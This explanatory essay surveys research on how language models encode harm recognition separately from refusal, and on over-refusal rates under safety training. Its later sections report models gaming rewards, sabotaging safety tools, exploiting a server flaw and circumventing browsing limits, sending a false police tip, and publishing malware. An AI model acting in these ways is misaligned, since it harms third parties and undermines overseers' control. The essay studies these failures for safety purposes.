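Models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so a direction found this way might represent refusal instead of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by including harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They recorded activations in chat versions of three open models, Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2, at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which also includes the markers that chat software adds to show where the request ends.

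When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The activations therefore reflected harmfulness at the first point and what the model was about to do at the second. Zhao and colleagues derived a direction from each point and, in Llama2, measured a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

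Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the models refuse it, so the researchers could not distinguish the directions' effects by refusals alone. They therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The models answered "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

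A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that "No" is itself a negative word, so the refusal direction might only make such words more likely, without representing a decision to decline. Zhao and colleagues agreed that this was possible. The objection does not apply to the harmfulness direction, which pushed the answer towards "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal. Harm recognition can therefore persist when refusal fails, much as an oldfield mouse can detect a disc without running from it.

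*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried to link the two. It mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and computed the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. In the Llama model, the directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. *HARC* also found a second pair of directions in the activations for the first 32 tokens of the model's answer, which matter because the harmfulness signal sometimes appears only after the model has started to write.

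They then trained the models further, using a penalty that depends on how strongly a request activates each direction. For a harmful request, the penalty is

max(0, *m* − *h*) + max(0, *m* − *r*),

where *h* and *r* are the cosines between the activation and the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *m* is a target. Suppose *m* is 0.5, *h* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.1. The first term is zero because the harmfulness signal is already strong enough. The second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, *h*) + max(0, *r*), which pushes both signals down. Chua and colleagues applied the penalties to the activations for both the request and the answer, mostly in layers 25 to 28 of the Llama model and 21 to 24 of the Qwen model. A further penalty kept the models' answers to harmless requests close to the originals.

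The researchers tested the models on four sets of harmful requests designed to get past refusals. Coupling the directions reduced the average share that succeeded from 43% to 9% for Llama and from 63% to 13% for Qwen. On the hardest set, 29% still succeeded against Llama and 34% against Qwen. Those requests barely activated either direction, like request B in the example, so training had little to strengthen. Coupling can make a model refuse requests it recognizes as harmful, but it would do little against an unfamiliar harm unless the model already represented that harm as harmful.

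### Harms left out of training

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran one of the more direct tests of whether a model recognizes unfamiliar harm. They trained a small filter to label requests as safe or unsafe, using a dataset that sorts unsafe requests by topic. They chose four topics at random, removed every training example about them, and trained the filter again. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe requests the filter catches with the share of its unsafe labels that are correct.

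| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without these four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The filter did about as well on three of the four topics left out of its training as it did when trained on them, but its score for copyright dropped sharply. If the test for each topic contained only unsafe requests, so that false alarms were impossible, these scores mean that the filter caught about 77% of copyright requests after full training and 45% after training without the four topics.

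A likely reason is that some topics closely resembled others that remained in the training data. When disinformation was removed, for example, the training set still included a separate category for misinformation that causes material harm. A request to reproduce a novel has much less in common with requests about hate speech or cyberattacks, and Shepard's law would predict a weaker response to something further from the trained examples. The experiment covered only four topics, too few to establish how performance falls with distance from those examples. The filter's underlying network had also learned from ordinary text beforehand, which makes it less naive than the mouse.

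Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used held-out harms to study how models produce harmful answers. They looked for the individual weights, the adjustable numbers in a network, that such answers depend on. For each weight *W* they calculated

score = *W* × (rate of change of *L* with *W*),

where *L* is higher the less likely the model is to give a certain harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes *L* by roughly minus the score. If *W* is 0.2 and the rate of change is −3, the score is −0.6, and removing the weight raises *L* by about 0.6, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that ordinary tasks also needed.

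Orgad and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers by removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. To test whether different harms share these weights, they identified the weights using examples from one category, such as malware, excluding any that overlapped with the test category. Removing these weights also substantially reduced harmful answers about hate speech and physical harm. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while those for a harmful category hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

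Afterwards, the models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Models therefore produce many kinds of harmful content partly through shared mechanisms, which are largely separate from the ones they use to recognize harm. Safety training seems to create much of this separation. In models without that training, reducing harmful answers did more damage to other abilities.

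Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model at several stages of training, found that subcategories of harm had related directions but did not converge on a single one. A model may therefore have several overlapping harm detectors, and it would most easily recognise a new harm that was close to what one of them already detects.

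Harm-related activity also carries over between languages. Using one collection of hazardous technical questions, *SEDATE* (2026) identified a set of neurons associated with harmful content and directions for adjusting their activity. It then applied both, without retraining, to other collections and to languages not used to choose the neurons. The models became safer in every case, and the effect was only modestly weaker in the new languages. Simple word-matching is unlikely to explain this result, because a translated request has the same meaning but different words. However, the harms were not new, and the models had probably learned the test languages in their original training.

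### Harm or surface wording

A probe fitted to a network's activations can look accurate without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on seven open models. Accuracy was above 98% when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests, but ranged from 0% to 43% on harmful requests from two other datasets.

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so scores below that suggest that the probes had learned something misleading. One of the harmful training sets consisted of forbidden questions, while the harmless examples came from a collection of instructions. A probe could separate the two by detecting questions, and would then classify harmful instructions as safe.

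Three further experiments suggest that probes can rely on wording. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets, so those datasets could not show whether a probe detected anything beyond wording. Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified most of the requests as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark that uses alarming words in innocent contexts, such as "How to kill a Python process".

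*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes safety probes that transferred better. The probes were trained on activations from Gemma-3-27b, one of the models Wang's team used, and worked relatively well on three new datasets, although many of the inputs they flagged were not labeled harmful. The researchers attribute these mismatches mainly to differences in how harm is defined in each dataset.

The two studies used different training data and read different layers, so both results can be correct. Wang's experiments show that a probe will use a shortcut when the training data offers one, but the model may still represent harm in a way that a better probe could find. Zhao's results are harder to explain by wording, because adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about a request whose words stayed the same. However, that experiment does not show that the direction would respond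 to an unfamiliar harm. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* similarly warns that scores on familiar data are often misleading.

### A fear-like response to a drug dose

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with a written equivalent of the control stimuli in the mouse experiments. They first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "calm". They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which is similar to how one finds a harmfulness direction. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

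Anthropic's researchers then gave the model a message from a user who had just taken Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain, and changed only the stated dose. They measured the model's activity just before its reply and report that it rose along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" direction as the dose became life-threatening. The message contained no frightening words, so the change in activity depended on what the number meant for someone taking that drug.

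The paracetamol result is good evidence of an abstract feature, because the same direction also responded to a message about a break-in. But it is weak evidence that Claude can recognize unfamiliar dangers, because Claude had very probably read about paracetamol overdoses in training. A harder test would use a fictional drug and give the model enough information to work out a toxic dose.

The emotion directions also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "hostile" direction while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's score by an average of 303 points. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, a drop that large in one's score would make the model reject it about 85% of the time. Emotion directions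 also influenced how often the model flattered users or used blackmail in tests. The researchers stress that these results do not imply that the model feels anything. LeDoux draws a similar distinction between defensive circuits and conscious fear.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Abstract features can also spread bad behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Training on similar code did not have this effect when the user in the examples requested it for a security class. The models had apparently learned something broader than a coding habit, perhaps a willingness to harm the person they were helping.

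Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights behind emergent misalignment, using models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They identified these weights using a model trained on one topic, then removed them from the original model before training it on another. In most combinations, this reduced misaligned answers outside the training topic, and the model still learned to give the bad advice. Removing random weights or the weights that support answers to harmful requests didn't have the same effect. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to have its own mechanism, which is shared across topics.

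Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that narrow training weakens a refusal signal shared across all kinds of harm. This could explain why a model trained to accept one kind of harmful request also accepts others. It does not easily explain hostile answers to innocent questions, because a model that never refuses could still answer those questions helpfully.

The narrow training need not involve harmful advice. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 study in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks. The model learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

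The same kind of spread occurred in the opposite direction in Del Pinal's experiments, where safety training on harassment or illegal acts also made models safer in other areas. Broad features therefore help models generalize both good and bad behavior beyond the areas they were trained on.

### Needless refusals

For a language model, a needless refusal is a false alarm and a harmful answer is a miss. Chua and colleagues measured both errors after several kinds of safety training. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded and the share of harmless XSTest questions that each model refused.

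| Safety training | Harmful requests that succeeded: Llama | Harmful requests that succeeded: Qwen | Harmless questions refused: Llama | Harmless questions refused: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 43.0% | 63.2% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Imitating example refusals | 15.7% | 25.7% | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| Learning to prefer safe answers | 6.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 16.5% |
| RepBend, which changes internal activity more broadly | 7.8% | 1.9% | 87.8% | 100% |
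| HARC | 9.2% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

The Qwen model trained with RepBend was the safest by the first measure, but it refused every harmless question. It gave 11.4 fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful requests than the HARC model did, and 97.4 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. By the rule given earlier, if one request in a thousand were harmful, RepBend would be the better choice only if a harmful answer did more than about 8,500 times as much damage as a needless refusal. XSTest contains unusually alarming questions, so most models would refuse everyday requests at lower rates than those in the table.

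HARC reduced both errors on this test, so a model can sometimes be made safer without becoming less useful. On a second test of needless refusals, however, the Llama model's rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1%. All these figures come from small open models, and larger commercial systems may behave differently.

Training data can matter as much as the method. The larger of two filters that Islam and Surdeanu tested wrongly flagged 22% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on one dataset, but only 1.6% after training on another.

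Developers can also make a false alarm less damaging. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model based on whether its answers are safe, instead of teaching it to accept or refuse each request outright. A user with a suspicious-looking question can then get the safe part of an answer. In OpenAI's tests, the method kept or improved safety in every category of harm and made answers more helpful. This lowers C_F in the cost rule, so caution is justified for more requests.

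### From judging text to taking action

Most of these tests measure whether a model can recognize harmful text. But a model that browses websites and runs programs as an agent can also cause harm while carrying out a harmless request. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases of unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

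According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages on July 18 when it sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

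A filter that read only the original instruction would have had little basis for blocking it. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The harm came from combining an ordinary task, a page about a real death and an invented statement. The tip alone does not show whether the model missed this harm or recognised it and continued.

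The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded it. In its written reasoning, the model had concluded that doing so would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, citing the date, 2026, as part of the evidence. A text-only test of whether publishing malware is harmful would have missed this failure, because the model recognized the harm but misjudged its situation.

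Similar failures occurred in another test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases. The rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the runs show what the model would do without those safeguards.

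*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic has since added, which looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier does not rely on the model's own judgement, but it can still miss other kinds of harm, such as a false tip sent through an ordinary web form by a model with permission to browse. After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
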